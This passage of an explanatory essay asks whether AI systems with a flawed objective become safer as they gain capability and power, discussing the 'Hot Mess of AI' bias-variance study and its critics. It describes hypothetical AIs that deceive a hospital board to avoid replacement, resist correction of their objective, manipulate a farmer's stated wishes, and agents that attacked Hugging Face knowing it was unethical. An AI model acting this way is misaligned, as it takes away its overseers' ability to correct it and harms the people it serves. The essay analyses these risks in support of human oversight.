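or gives them nothing if N is 99 or less.

| The AI's resources N | Units it gives people | Share of what people want that they get |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.2 | 99.99% |

This AI becomes far better for people as it gains power, although its values never change. As it grows richer, a gift of a given size takes a smaller share of its wealth. But the result depends on people's wants taking few resources to satisfy. If people wanted as large a share of everything as possible, the AI would give them nothing at any level of wealth, because it would value each unit 99 times as much for its own project. The AI must also understand people's aims correctly, or it may give them plenty of something they don't want.

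### Whether stronger models fail consistently

An AI may also fail without pursuing any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' failures are by splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between an AI's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right depth of water for a field is 10 centimeters. An AI that always chooses 14 has an average squared error of 16, all from bias. An AI that chooses 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Steady pursuit of a wrong goal would show up as bias.

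They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software problems, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance.

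Models reason longer about harder questions, which could explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer ones were about as accurate but much less consistent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the extra inconsistency could come from the questions rather than the models, because a long chain of reasoning may justify more answers than a short one can.

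As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they improved more quickly at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably. The researchers suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like AIs pursuing a goal nobody trained them to have. One of their examples is an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

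In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the share of error from variance does not measure how dangerous the remaining bias is. He also points out that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. In reply, members of the paper's team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency across repeated attempts, and that they had overstated some of the implications for alignment. They defended the result about longer tasks, but made an exception for models trained directly to pursue a goal contrary to people's interests.

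That exception covers most of the danger from a flawed objective. The test questions had well-defined right answers, and the researchers believed the training objectives for these tasks were not seriously wrong. Hägele and colleagues worry that where the training objective is wrong, its error will dominate as models become more capable. Suppose the farm's AI aims for 14 centimeters instead of 10 and misses its own target with a standard deviation of 6. Its average squared error is 16 + 36 = 52, of which the wrong target accounts for 31%. If greater skill cuts the standard deviation to 1, the error falls to 17, but the wrong target accounts for 94% of it.

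Averaging several attempts has a similar effect. For o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. A hospital could therefore catch many random mistakes by running its AI several times but still miss an error in the AI's objective.

This study's research took place in the summer of 2025. A year later, hundreds of agents worked together for days to attack Hugging Face, which doesn't look like random failure. Randomness also limits harm but doesn't eliminate it. On the farm, even an AI that set the 40-centimeter valve at random lost money on average.

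### Knowing what people want

A more capable AI should also understand people better. An AI that could run a city's hospitals would surely know that the city doesn't want it to turn away dying patients. Grace suggests that if an AI learned a person's values as well as AIs have learned faces, it might act on those values better than the person does.

However, an AI can know what people want without being motivated by it. The agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, for example, did so even though they knew it was unethical. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of why capability improves beliefs more reliably than goals. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which give the AI a reason to correct it. But a wrong goal may cause no such failure, because a plan that serves it can work exactly as the AI expected.

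Better understanding helps if the AI's objective refers to what people want. Suppose a new farm AI wants to maximize the real value of the harvest but believes that more water always increases it. Once it learns that too much water kills crops, it will choose a depth near 10 centimeters. The original AI could learn the same fact and still open the valve fully, because it values the water itself. It might use its better understanding of the farmer only to predict when he would try to stop it.

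Making the objective refer to people's wishes doesn't fully solve the problem, because an AI that aims to do whatever the farmer says he wants can succeed by changing what he says. More knowledge about farming won't fix this error, which is about whose judgment counts and under what conditions.

### Whether secure power removes the reasons for cruelty

Power may corrupt people mainly because they are afraid of losing it. According to an argument from August 2026, completely secure power would make most people better. Historical rulers had rivals who might kill them, advisers who flattered them, and subjects whose labor or land they wanted. Leopold II's regime abused people in the Congo to profit from rubber. Rulers also did great harm through ignorance. One Soviet regional party chief promised to triple meat production, and his region slaughtered so many animals that it crippled later production.

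A ruler with a loyal superintelligent AI would have no rivals to fear, could get honest advice, and could make everyone else rich at almost no cost. On this view, decades of safety and reflection would probably bring out the kindness that most people already have. The author puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, but calls these predictions guesses and accepts that a truly cruel ruler would be a disaster.

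This argument assumes that the ruler already cares at least a little about other people and that the AI is loyal. The argument applies only partly to an AI whose own objective was wrong from the start. If the hospital AI deceives the board only to avoid being replaced, it has no reason to continue once nobody can replace it. But it still has a reason to turn away dying patients, because doing so lowers its count of hospital deaths.

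Reflection may not help either. A person might come to regret an old ambition after thinking about it in safety, but an AI that judges every possible change by its current objective would usually see a better objective as a loss. Wealth makes an AI generous if it gives people's aims a little weight, as in the example with N units of resources, but not if it gives them none. Secure power also takes away people's chance to correct the objective, which matters much more when the objective is wrong than when the ruler is merely frightened.

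### When extra power is safe to add

Extra power is certain to leave people no worse off if it improves the best available result by enough. Let e be the largest error in the AI's objective across all the options it has after gaining the power. Its choice is then at most 2e worse than the best of those options. If the power improves the best available result by at least 2e, its choice is at least as good as the old best result, and so at least as good as whatever it chose before.

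For example, replacing the farm's 1-centimeter valve with a 5-centimeter one raises the best possible harvest from $950 to $3,750. This $2,800 gain is larger than 2e ($2,500), so the change is bound to help. Going from 5 to 10 centimeters raises the best possible harvest by only $1,250, while 2e rises to $10,000. The larger valve happens to help here too, but the farmer would need to know more about the AI's errors to be sure.

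People will rarely know e for a hospital, but they can still tell which additions of power are safer. A faster computer would probably make the bed scheduler more useful, because it can reduce deaths only by choosing schedules that improve care. More money would help if the AI gives some weight to everything patients need and recognizes diminishing returns. Added power also does little harm if the AI's objective gives it no reason to use that power, or if the AI cares enough about people's aims and understands them correctly.

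None of this makes it safe to give the AI power over the people who supervise it. An objective can be almost exactly right about patients and still give no weight to the board's ability to change its mind. The city could give such an AI more beds to schedule and better information about them, while people continue to appoint the board members and auditors.
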